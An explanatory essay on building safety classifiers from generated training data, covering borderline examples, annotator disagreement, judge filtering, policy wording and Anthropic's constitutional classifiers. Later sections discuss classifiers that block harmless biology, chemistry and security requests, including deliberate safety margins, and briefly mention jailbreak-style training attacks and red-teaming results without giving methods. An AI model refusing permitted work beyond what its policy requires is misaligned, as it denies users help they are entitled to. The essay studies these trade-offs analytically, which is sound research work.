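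Developers can check for stereotypes before training on the generated cases. One way is to run an existing classifier on them, since training on cases it already labels correctly and confidently is unlikely to improve it much. Another is to train a very simple classifier on only the first few words of each text. If it can separate the threats from the near misses, the texts have stereotyped openings that reveal the label.

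Developers can also look for difficult cases among real texts. For their second round of labelling, Padhi and colleagues ran an early version of their classifier on data it hadn't trained on, then sent human annotators 1,000 items whose scores for "safe" and "unsafe" were nearly equal. This method finds cases that are hard for that particular classifier, without relying on anyone's idea of what a hard case looks like. But it misses cases that the classifier gets wrong with confidence. In the earlier example, the generalized context model gave the remark about the wooden house only a 0.7% chance of being a threat, so a search for scores near 50% would have missed it. A language model can write a hundred variations on such a case, but only after someone notices the mistake, perhaps because the witness complains.

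## Who decides the label of a borderline example?

A hundred variations on the remark about the wooden house help a classifier only if they are labeled correctly, and the texts nearest the boundary are the hardest to label.

Random labelling mistakes matter less than consistent ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 texts spread evenly over a severity scale from 0 to 10, and the policy puts the line at 5. One labeller gets a fifth of the texts between 4 and 6 wrong, at random. That makes 40 wrong labels, but most labels at every point on the scale are still right, so a classifier with enough data will still put the line at 5. A second labeller is consistent but thinks the line is at 5.4. This also makes 40 wrong labels, but they are all on texts between 5 and 5.4. The classifier learns a line at 5.4, and more texts from the same labeller only reinforce that line.

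### When one model writes, labels and checks

A language model that writes examples, labels them and discards any it judges mislabelled is like the second labeller. If the model counts a remark as a threat only when the remark mentions harm, it will write veiled threats about burning houses but label "I know when your kids get home" as harmless. If the same model also writes the test, a classifier trained on its examples will score almost perfectly. Nothing in the process would reveal that, under the policy, knowledge of someone's home life is a sign of threat.

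In the simplest case, a generated example gets whatever label the developer asked for. In *When in Doubt, Cascade*, Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe an IBM detector for social bias that kept flagging texts that mentioned a prejudice in order to reject it. To fix this, they had a model write pairs of biased and unbiased statements, and kept the requested labels. They treated the unbiased statements as examples of mentioning a stereotype without endorsing it. But in one pair, the counterpart to "Pagans are superficial and materialistic" says that pagans have varied values and priorities, without mentioning the stereotype.

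The generated pairs still reduced false alarms. In a test of about 10,000 texts, the original detector wrongly flagged 82% of replies to hate speech. When a second model, trained on the pairs, rechecked everything the detector flagged, this fell to 33%, but the share of hate speech missed rose from 5% to 8%. Some of the remaining false alarms may come from pairs like the one about pagans.

Using different models to write and check the labels helps, but the labels still depend on where those models draw the line. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to judge requests against whatever policies the developer supplies. The requests came from public datasets, but models wrote the policies, a Google model wrote the verdicts, and an OpenAI model accepted or rejected them. The researchers acknowledge that their test of unfamiliar policies came from the same process.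 One person reviewed 82 verdicts and agreed with the OpenAI model on whether they were correct 93% of the time. That is reassuring about ordinary cases, but the sample probably contains few borderline ones.

An example's label can depend on which model assigns it. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five models label chatbot replies about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies, even when both came from the same family. A detailed policy might reduce the disagreement, but a developer who switches models could easily change one label in ten.

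### How quality control removes the edge

Developers often keep an example only if several judges accept its label. Suppose three judges each accept a given label with probability 0.95 on clear cases and 0.6 on borderline ones, independently of one another. All three accept 0.95³, or about 86%, of the clear cases, but only 0.6³, or about 22%, of the borderline ones. This is what happens to 1,000 generated examples:

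| | Clear cases | Borderline cases | Borderline share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| All three judges must accept | 686 | 43 | 6% |
| Two of the three must accept | 794 | 130 | 14% |

A developer who worked hard to get 200 borderline cases would lose 157 of them to quality control.

The filter also makes the surviving labels look less disputed than they are. Suppose the developer generates equal numbers of disputed remarks labelled "threat" and "not a threat", and judges accept the first label 60% of the time and the second 40%. Requiring all three judges to agree keeps 21.6% of the remarks labelled "threat" and 6.4% of the others. About 77% of the surviving remarks are therefore labelled "threat", and a classifier trained on them would be more confident in that label than the judges were.

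Real judges aren't independent, especially if they are copies of one model with different instructions. If they always agreed, requiring unanimity would keep 60% of the borderline cases, but three judges would be no better than one. The surviving cases would be those that are easy for the model to label.

Rewriting rejected texts, as *BARRED* does, can recover some of the lost borderline examples. If each rewrite is as borderline as the original, one extra attempt raises the share accepted from 22% to 39%, and three extra attempts raise it to 62%. But a rewrite may be easier to label than the original. If every rewrite turns a borderline case into a clear one, one extra attempt produces an accepted example for 89% of the original cases, but about three quarters of those examples are no longer borderline. The developer should therefore check whether the rewrites are still borderline, as well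 as how many pass.

Another option is to measure disagreement and keep the disputed examples. Kazemi Rad and colleagues had three models each judge every pairing of a request with a policy 32 times. They marked a pairing as difficult if at least 5 of any one model's verdicts differed from its most common one, and they kept enough difficult pairings in the training data. Their classifier had an F1 score of 90.0% on easy pairings and 63.5% on difficult ones. But two of the three models used to define difficulty also wrote and checked the "correct" verdicts, so some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels.

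### How much people disagree

People don't agree on a single right answer either. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of a chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations where users had tried to provoke unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same rating. Of the remaining judgments, about 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

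Most raters disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the experts considered the reply unsafe and most raters considered it safe, and in 4% the reverse was true. A classifier that learned the experts' boundary perfectly would therefore seem much too strict to this group of raters. The experts help write the rating guidelines, so their labels are probably closer to the policy. A developer has to decide which boundary the classifier should learn before anyone can say whether a label is right.

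Annotators often disagree most when choosing between neighbouring categories. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set they disagreed on 950 posts, and for 405 of these (42.6%) the only dispute was whether the post was hate speech or offensive. A standard classifier trained on the majority labels was 80% accurate on posts with unanimous labels and 58% on disputed ones.

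A classifier could show this drop even if it handled hard cases well. Suppose that 60% of all possible annotators would call each disputed post hateful, and that the classifier always labels these posts hateful. Among posts that split a panel of three, the two-person majority will say "hateful" only 60% of the time. The classifier would therefore score 60%, even though it always matched the view of most people. Real posts vary, and HateXplain has three labels, but 58% may be close to the best possible score when the labels come from three people.

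### Error, vague rules or different values?

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three reasons for disagreement. Annotators may misunderstand the task, the policy may be vague, or people may have different values. Better instructions fix misunderstandings, and a clearer policy fixes vagueness, but when values differ, someone has to decide whose judgment should count. If annotators disagree about whether "Someone should teach you a lesson" is a threat, one of them may have overlooked that the writer was quoting somebody, the policy may not specify whether a threat has to mention violence, or the annotators may differ in how they weigh the target's fear against the writer's freedom to be rude.

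The researchers looked for these reasons in the DICES ratings by fitting a simple set of rules to each rater's labels and comparing it with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters had marked safe replies as unsafe because the user's messages were harmful. This was an error, since the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The instructions didn't specify whether this was acceptable, so the researchers attribute the disagreement to the policy.

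They also found differences between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded warmly before asking about Mount Everest. Most Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. But the DICES team kept only 28 Millennials and 27 older raters, so such examples are weak evidence about whole generations. Oesterling and colleagues also note that vagueness is hard to separate from values, because making a vague rule precise usually means choosing between values.

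HateXplain provides some evidence that annotators don't disagree simply because they are careless, since they also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive. In 58% of these pairs, the two people had more than half of their highlighted words in common. They had apparently noticed the same words and judged them differently. But if a post contains one slur, even a careless annotator will probably highlight it. The researchers also acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to rule out noise.

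In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators of toxic comments sorted their own disagreements into errors, cases where different answers were both correct, disagreements that followed from an earlier one, and disagreements they couldn't explain in any of these ways. The work was so slow that they did it for only a small part of the data.

Asking the same people again a few weeks later, as McCloskey and Glucksberg did, would be a cheaper way to tell settled views from uncertain or careless answers.

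### Writing a clearer policy

If the policy is vague, a developer can use disagreements to improve it instead of discarding the texts that caused them. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, developed a method for this called Binocular Labeling:

1. A person writes a policy, and a language model rewrites it in different words with the same meaning.
2. An AI labelling tool labels the same texts under both versions.
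3. People review only the texts whose two labels differ, and revise the policy to settle them.
4. They repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 score above 0.9.

If one version prohibits "threatening to hurt someone" and the other "expressing an intention to cause injury", the lesson remark might get a different label under each. The policy's writer would then have to decide whether a threat can be implied.

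People look at far fewer texts this way, but they never see the ones that get the same wrong label twice. The goal is a policy that independent human readers would apply in the same way, but the stopping rule tests only whether one AI tool gives the same answers under two wordings. People might still disagree about a policy that passes. Agreement also doesn't make a policy sensible, since everyone could apply a rule that any mention of a house is a threat.

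The method also limits what a policy can cover. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, and they acknowledge that very subjective categories may never reach 0.9. Under such a policy, the witness's trial could count towards whether the house remark is a threat only if the text mentioned the trial. Their finished classifier had an F1 score of 91% for hate speech but 73% for harassment. They don't know whether harassment is harder to define or their data for it was inconsistent.

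A policy can address disputes between neighbouring categories by stating where one ends and the other begins. In one of Kazemi Rad and colleagues' methods for generating policies, a model gets two related labels and works out where they overlap. It then writes several policies, at least one of which must exclude content that belongs under the other label. For threats and harassment, such a policy might read: "Repeated insults are harassment, not threats, unless the writer suggests that the target will be hurt." This addresses the kind of dispute common in HateXplain. But people can still disagree about what counts as suggesting harm, and a model chooses the line unless someone reviews it. The researchers' experiments don't show how much these policies contributed to the classifier's performance.

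### Labels that leave room for disagreement

A developer can also add a third category for borderline texts, as the Qwen team did with its "controversial" label. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team found that doubling the share of safe training examples made a model reclassify some borderline texts as safe. They used this effect to create the label by splitting their data in half and training a strict and a lenient model on each half, with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of models then labelled the other half, and the texts on which they conflicted became "controversial", so the label reflects disagreement between models rather than among people.

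The label therefore marks texts whose classification depends on the training mix. People would probably disagree about many of these texts, but both models could still give the same answer for a text that people disagree about. The table shows F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version on three sets of prompts, with and without the third label.

| Benchmark | Two labels | Third label, strict mode | Third label, loose mode |
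|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1% | 66.2% | 80.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| Aegis | 86.1% | 90.9% | 75.3% |

The third label improves the score by 5 to 10 points in the right mode, but in the wrong mode the classifier does worse than it would with two labels. The developer still has to decide how to treat controversial texts, but can now choose differently for a children's app and a crime-writing tool without retraining the classifier.

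Graded labels preserve more detail. If two of three annotators call a post hateful and one calls it offensive, the training label can be 67% hateful and 33% offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues compared a classifier trained on such labels with one trained on majority votes. They also tested a third that learned each annotator's judgments separately and averaged the predictions.

| | Majority vote | Graded labels | Separate annotators |
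|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Neither alternative made the classifier more accurate, but both made it less confident in its mistakes. The researchers conclude that the problem is how people label the posts, and recommend rating harm on a scale from 1 to 5. But their accuracy figures measure agreement with the majority vote, so a classifier gets no credit for correctly predicting that people will split two to one.

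Good graded labels require many ratings per example. If a remark divides the public evenly, three annotators will still all agree a quarter of the time, and the remark will look like a clear case. The DICES team avoided this problem by collecting about a hundred ratings per conversation. For generated examples, a developer could at least keep the model judges' votes and use them as graded labels, instead of discarding every text without unanimous support. The developer would then need to check those votes against people's, because models may disagree about different remarks than people do.

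### Sending hard cases to people

A deployed classifier can also refer uncertain cases to a person. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend this for contested posts. Nagireddy and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a larger model instead, which is cheaper but leaves the decision with a model.

Referral takes a lot of time. Raters in the DICES study took a median of two minutes per conversation, though they answered many questions about each one. At that speed, a platform that handled a million posts a day and referred 1% of them would need about 333 hours of reading every day. Referral also depends on the classifier's confidence being low when it is wrong. The confidence of the classifier trained on majority votes averaged 71% when it confused hateful posts with offensive ones. A rule that referred only posts with confidence below 60% would miss many of those mistakes.

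Having people settle disputed cases before training takes much less time. One person could read 1,000 disputed examples in about 33 hours at the same speed. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that reviewers should include members of the groups that the posts target, since they may judge borderline posts differently. But reviewing exposes them to more abuse, so the researchers call for fair pay, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

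Reviewers can't settle a case if the policy leaves it open, because each would have to invent a rule. Whoever is responsible for the policy has to decide whether "Someone should teach you a lesson" counts as a threat. They can then add the remark to the policy as an example, as Chakrabarti and colleagues do with borderline cases, so that the people and models labeling later texts don't each have to decide it again.

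## What has happened with deployed classifiers trained on generated data?

Developers can settle some disputed cases before training, but many hard cases appear only once people use the classifier. Anthropic's classifiers are the best-documented example. The company explained in 2025 how it generated their training data, and in 2026 it revised some of the classifiers because they blocked too many harmless requests.

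### From two lists to a training set

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described a classifier for chemical weapons. Its restricted list covers obtaining, making and using the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on them. The permitted list is much longer and has three parts:

| Part of the permitted list | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | Baking, soap, the colours of fireworks, school lab procedures |
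| Harmful, but not chemistry | Making a fake ID, running a Ponzi scheme |
| Harmless and not chemistry | Making a sandwich, reviewing a film, purifying natural gas |

Fake IDs are on the list of permitted topics because this classifier screens for only one kind of harm, and other safeguards have to handle the rest.

Some of the permitted topics are worded much like restricted ones. The restricted list mentions purifying chemicals, concentrating them and scaling up production. The permitted list includes purifying natural gas, increasing one's concentration at work and scaling up agriculture. The roughly 40 permitted chemistry topics are further from the restricted ones. Most concern the home, the classroom or a general account of some industry.

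The researchers turned these lists into training data in five steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model wrote requests covering the topics on both lists.
2. For each request, the model wrote harmful and harmless replies.
3. Another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
4. The researchers added the translations, paraphrases and jailbreak styles mentioned earlier, changed the chatbot's background instructions, and combined these changes.
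5. They added harmless requests and replies from outside contractors. They didn't use real users' conversations for this.

The second step gives the classifier something like contrast pairs, since the same request appears with replies on both sides of the category boundary. The fourth step adds only limited variety, because the changes are meant to preserve each text's meaning. For example, "I will kill you" is still a blunt threat when translated into French, and translation won't add a topic that is missing from both lists.

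Classifiers built on a base model also did better than classifiers built on a finished chatbot. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's safety training conflicts with the classifier's policy. For example, the chatbot may have learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, when the policy covers only chemical weapons.

### Why harmless examples helped catch harmful ones

To see whether the permitted list was useful, the researchers trained classifiers without the texts generated from it. These classifiers still had the contractors' harmless texts. Including the generated ones improved robustness by over 40% at a fixed limit on false positives. (The paper doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points.)

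Harmless examples help a classifier catch more harm because they allow the developer to lower the threshold. Suppose a developer will accept false positives on 1% of harmless requests. School chemistry questions make up 5% of those requests, and the classifier's scores for them are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. All other harmless requests score near zero. To stay within the limit, the developer has to set the threshold at 0.82, which lets four fifths of the school chemistry questions through. If harmful requests score evenly between 0.6 and 1, the classifier misses 55% of them.

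Now suppose the developer adds school chemistry requests to the training data, labeled as harmless, and the scores for such requests drop to between 0.2 and 0.6. The developer can then lower the threshold to 0.52, and the classifier catches every harmful request without training on any new harmful examples.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the three parts of the permitted list one at a time. Each removal made both the request classifier and the reply classifier worse, especially the reply classifier. No single part mattered most for both, so the harmless chemistry wasn't clearly more valuable than the entries about sandwiches and Ponzi schemes. A developer who generated only near misses, like the harmless chemistry, would probably end up with worse classifiers.

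More data and more kinds of variation also helped. The researchers measured these gains on disguised versions of ten questions about chemical weapons. This is a good test of whether a classifier recognises a familiar question in unfamiliar wording, but it can't show whether the classifier would recognise a kind of harmful question that the people who wrote the rules hadn't thought of.

Preliminary experiments suggested that the harmless requests a classifier keeps blocking can reveal topics missing from its permitted list. When the researchers added those topics, generated new examples and retrained the classifier, false positives fell. As in Levi and colleagues' method, the classifier's mistakes determine which cases to generate.

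### Near misses that made the data worse

Sharma and colleagues also had a model write attempts to get past the safeguards. To balance these, they could add a nearly equal number of harmless conversations about harmful subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. These conversations were deliberately generated to fall just outside the harm category. The researchers left both the attempts and the harmless conversations out of the chemical weapons classifier's training data. In preliminary tests, the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the restricted categories and made the data noisier.

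The printed examples are all plainly harmless, so the trouble presumably came from others. Some of those may have been harmful and therefore mislabeled, which would call for better checking. Or the labels may have been right but the classifier couldn't tell such similar texts apart, which would call for more examples or a more capable classifier. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

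The same kind of material had improved an earlier classifier with different rules, so near misses don't always make a classifier worse. When the researchers used this material, the attacks and harmless conversations together generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

The harmful examples had a similar problem. Some of the generated attacks got the chatbot to answer, but the answer had little to do with the original question. Classifiers trained on all of the attacks as harmful examples blocked too much. The researchers then kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped enough with what an unrestricted model would have told the user. This bases the label on what the chatbot revealed, which is better evidence of harm than the model's instructions to write something harmful.

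They advise other developers to check that "benign" examples don't come close to the boundary. This is sensible if nobody will verify the labels, but it removes the examples that show where the boundary is, much as requiring judges to be unanimous does.

### Where the errors fell

The finished classifiers blocked few ordinary conversations but many advanced chemistry questions. The table shows how often they blocked each kind of text, not counting any refusals by the chatbot itself.

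| Texts | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations with Claude | 0.38% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test written by experts at graduate level | 26.05% |

The first figure is about 19 conversations. A developer who looked only at this average would think the problem was solved, even though a research chemist might have one in four questions blocked.

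The low figures result partly from tuning. The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds to keep false positives below set limits on two collections of mostly ordinary requests, one of which included the 1,000 chemistry conversations. They didn't tune the classifiers on GPQA.

An earlier prototype covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, and it refused about 44% of Claude's traffic. Classifiers built with improved methods and the same rules for what was harmful refused about 1.74% and stopped more attacks. The changes included a much longer list of what was permitted, more varied data and new thresholds, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

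### A weak classifier or missing examples?

Sharma and colleagues think the GPQA errors mainly reflect the classifier's limited ability. A small model may not understand graduate chemistry well enough to tell a harmless synthesis from a dangerous one. In support, they trained classifiers of several sizes and found that larger ones generally made fewer false positives on chemistry questions when robustness was the same. (They held it at 20%, a long way from the 95% of attacks that the finished system stopped.)

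But the training data could also explain the errors. The permitted chemistry topics are mostly at household or school level, where the classifiers did well, and include very little graduate chemistry. A classifier trained on advanced chemistry mostly through harmful examples might learn to treat it as a sign of harm.

The result with larger classifiers doesn't show which explanation is right, because a more capable model can also generalise further from the same examples. If it already classes most graduate chemistry as harmless, it needs fewer training examples of harmless chemistry. The two explanations are also hard to separate using MMLU and GPQA, since the GPQA questions are both harder to understand and less like the training data.

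A small experiment could test whether the false positives came mainly from missing training examples or from the classifier's limited ability. Researchers could train a small and a large classifier on the original data, then train both again with harmless graduate chemistry added. If the additions brought the small classifier's false positives down to a few percent, missing examples were the main problem, but if only the large classifier improved, the main problem was the small classifier's limited ability. The preliminary finding that new permitted topics reduce false positives suggests that missing examples were at least part of the problem.

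### The successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system with a different design but much the same kind of generated training data. The original system had one classifier for requests and another for replies alone. The new system classifies each reply together with its request, because a reply can look harmless on its own but be harmful in context.

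The new system also saves money by working in two stages. The first stage is a detector that reuses calculations the chatbot has already made, so it needs very little extra computation. It checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the final system's refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. This overstates the improvement, because the two figures come from systems with different rules and thresholds. The reduction is about a third when the paper compares the final system with a newer version of the original design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate versions refused slightly less traffic than the final one.

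Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refusals. A rate of 0.05% is five refusals per 10,000 queries. If one of those 10,000 queries really sought help with a weapon and the system caught it, one refusal would be right and four would be mistakes. If harmful queries are rarer than that, nearly all of the refusals are mistakes, but we can't determine this from the rate alone.

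In the paper, the smaller detector stopped improving after about a quarter of the training examples, so generating more of the same kind would not have helped. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifier did, which is the weakness seen on GPQA.

For future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using data that better represents real traffic and generating examples to teach the intended boundary. The second suggestion conflicts with the earlier advice to keep harmless examples away from the boundary, unless someone checks the labels carefully.

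### Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much broader classifiers than before. Earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, most biology and chemistry requests went to a less capable model instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company said it was no longer sure the narrow set was enough, because newer models could help with real laboratory work.

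The model's classifiers together triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Like the 0.38% figure, this is an average over all users, so we can infer little from it about people who ask about biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* that users said harmless requests set off the safeguards and some sessions stopped partway through a task.

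A classifier that blocks nearly all biology mostly has to recognise a topic. This is easier than separating harmless biology from dangerous biology, and typical examples may well be enough to teach it. OpenAI also uses a topic classifier for biology, but as a first step. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a fast model determines whether a text concerns biology and, if it does, a second check that uses more compute separates the harmless from the dangerous.

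In August, Anthropic described how it had narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier. Over several weeks, staff consulted internal and external experts and rewrote the constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt. They generated new training data to match, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful research and on dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends (for example, growing a pathogen to make a live vaccine). In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

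Users could now ask about lab results, symptoms or school biology with far fewer interruptions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model because Anthropic considers these topics dual-use.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, says the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. In August, the 85% figure was for biology fallbacks in general. Either way, most of the improvement seems to have been in everyday questions. A question about a blood test is a fairly easy near miss for a classifier trained on some near misses. The hard cases fall between advanced medicine and dangerous research, and Anthropic chose to keep blocking much of that area.

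The case shows that a company can remove many false positives by rewriting its rules and retraining on data made from them. It is weaker evidence that the old examples were too typical. The launch classifier was supposed to block most biology, so when it blocked a question about symptoms, it may have been applying its policy correctly. Anthropic then changed the policy and the examples together. To isolate the effect of the examples, Anthropic would have to train two classifiers under the new rules, one with only typical harmless biology and one with borderline cases.

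### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some of Fable 5's false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In the earlier example with severity scores, the best boundary misclassified 15.9% of the harmful texts and 15.9% of the harmless ones. If a developer adds a margin by moving the boundary down to the average harmless score, the classifier misses only 2.3% of the harmful texts but flags half of the harmless ones. If harmful and harmless texts are equally common, this is the right choice when missing a harmful text is about seven times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Missing a request for help with a biological weapon could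 be far more than seven times as bad.

This classifier could flag half of all harmless texts even if its training examples were perfect, so a high rate of false positives doesn't show that the examples were too typical.

The order of the scores is better evidence, because a margin moves the threshold without changing their order. If a classifier gives a question about a child's fever a higher risk score than a request for help modifying a virus, the margin can't be the cause. Anthropic says the revised biology classifier is better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones, which would mean the order improved. The company also spent weeks on new rules and data when it could have moved the threshold in an afternoon, which suggests moving the threshold alone would have let too much through.

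### The cybersecurity classifiers

Computer security has an especially large area of dual use, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Anthropic has published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish:

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Making ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can verify who is asking |
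| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, though the margin catches some |

In the second category, the text of a request often doesn't show whether it is harmful. The same words may come from a hired tester or a thief, and more training examples won't help the classifier distinguish them. To deal with this, Anthropic verifies some customers and gives them a model with looser safeguards.

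The third category makes false positives hard to count, because Anthropic may consider a blocked low-risk request an intended result of the margin even though the user sees it as a mistake.

In June, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't describe the training data, but one would expect this result if a developer added harmful examples close to ordinary programming without enough harmless ones to match.

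With the next version, Fable 5.1, released in September, people using Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers. Some users had been looking for alternatives. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

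Anthropic's announcement describes the same improvement both as 60% fewer false positives and as 60% fewer interventions, but these are different measures. Part of the 60% came from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software flaws, though it still may not write code to exploit them. Blocking a request to look for flaws wasn't a false positive when the old policy forbade it, so permitting such requests reduces interventions without reducing false positives.

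Some evidence suggests the classifiers improved as well. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, because the model is more capable, and still had fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. A wider margin should produce more false positives if nothing else changes. But the policy did change, and Anthropic hasn't said how much of the drop in false positives came from that.

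### What a fall in fallbacks leaves out

None of these percentages measures missed harm. Suppose the old biology classifier sent 1,000 requests to the weaker model, and 20 of them were dangerous. The new one sends 150, a drop of 85%. Those 150 might include all 20 dangerous requests or only 5. In the second case, the company would have let through 15 dangerous requests, but the published figure would still be 85%.

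Anthropic tested for this, but in its August account it says only that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, and it gives no miss rate. There is more evidence about the 2026 successor to the original classifiers. People spent about 1,700 hours trying to get weapons-related information past it, and in roughly 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness. That is a demanding test of deliberate attacks, but the participants all worked on the same eight questions, so it provides little evidence about kinds of dangerous requests that nobody listed.

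A more informative test would use a fixed set of requests that experts had labelled under the new rules, including unusual dangerous requests and advanced harmless ones. Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on this set and publish both classifiers' error rates for each kind of request. It could publish these rates even though some of the dangerous examples would have to stay secret.
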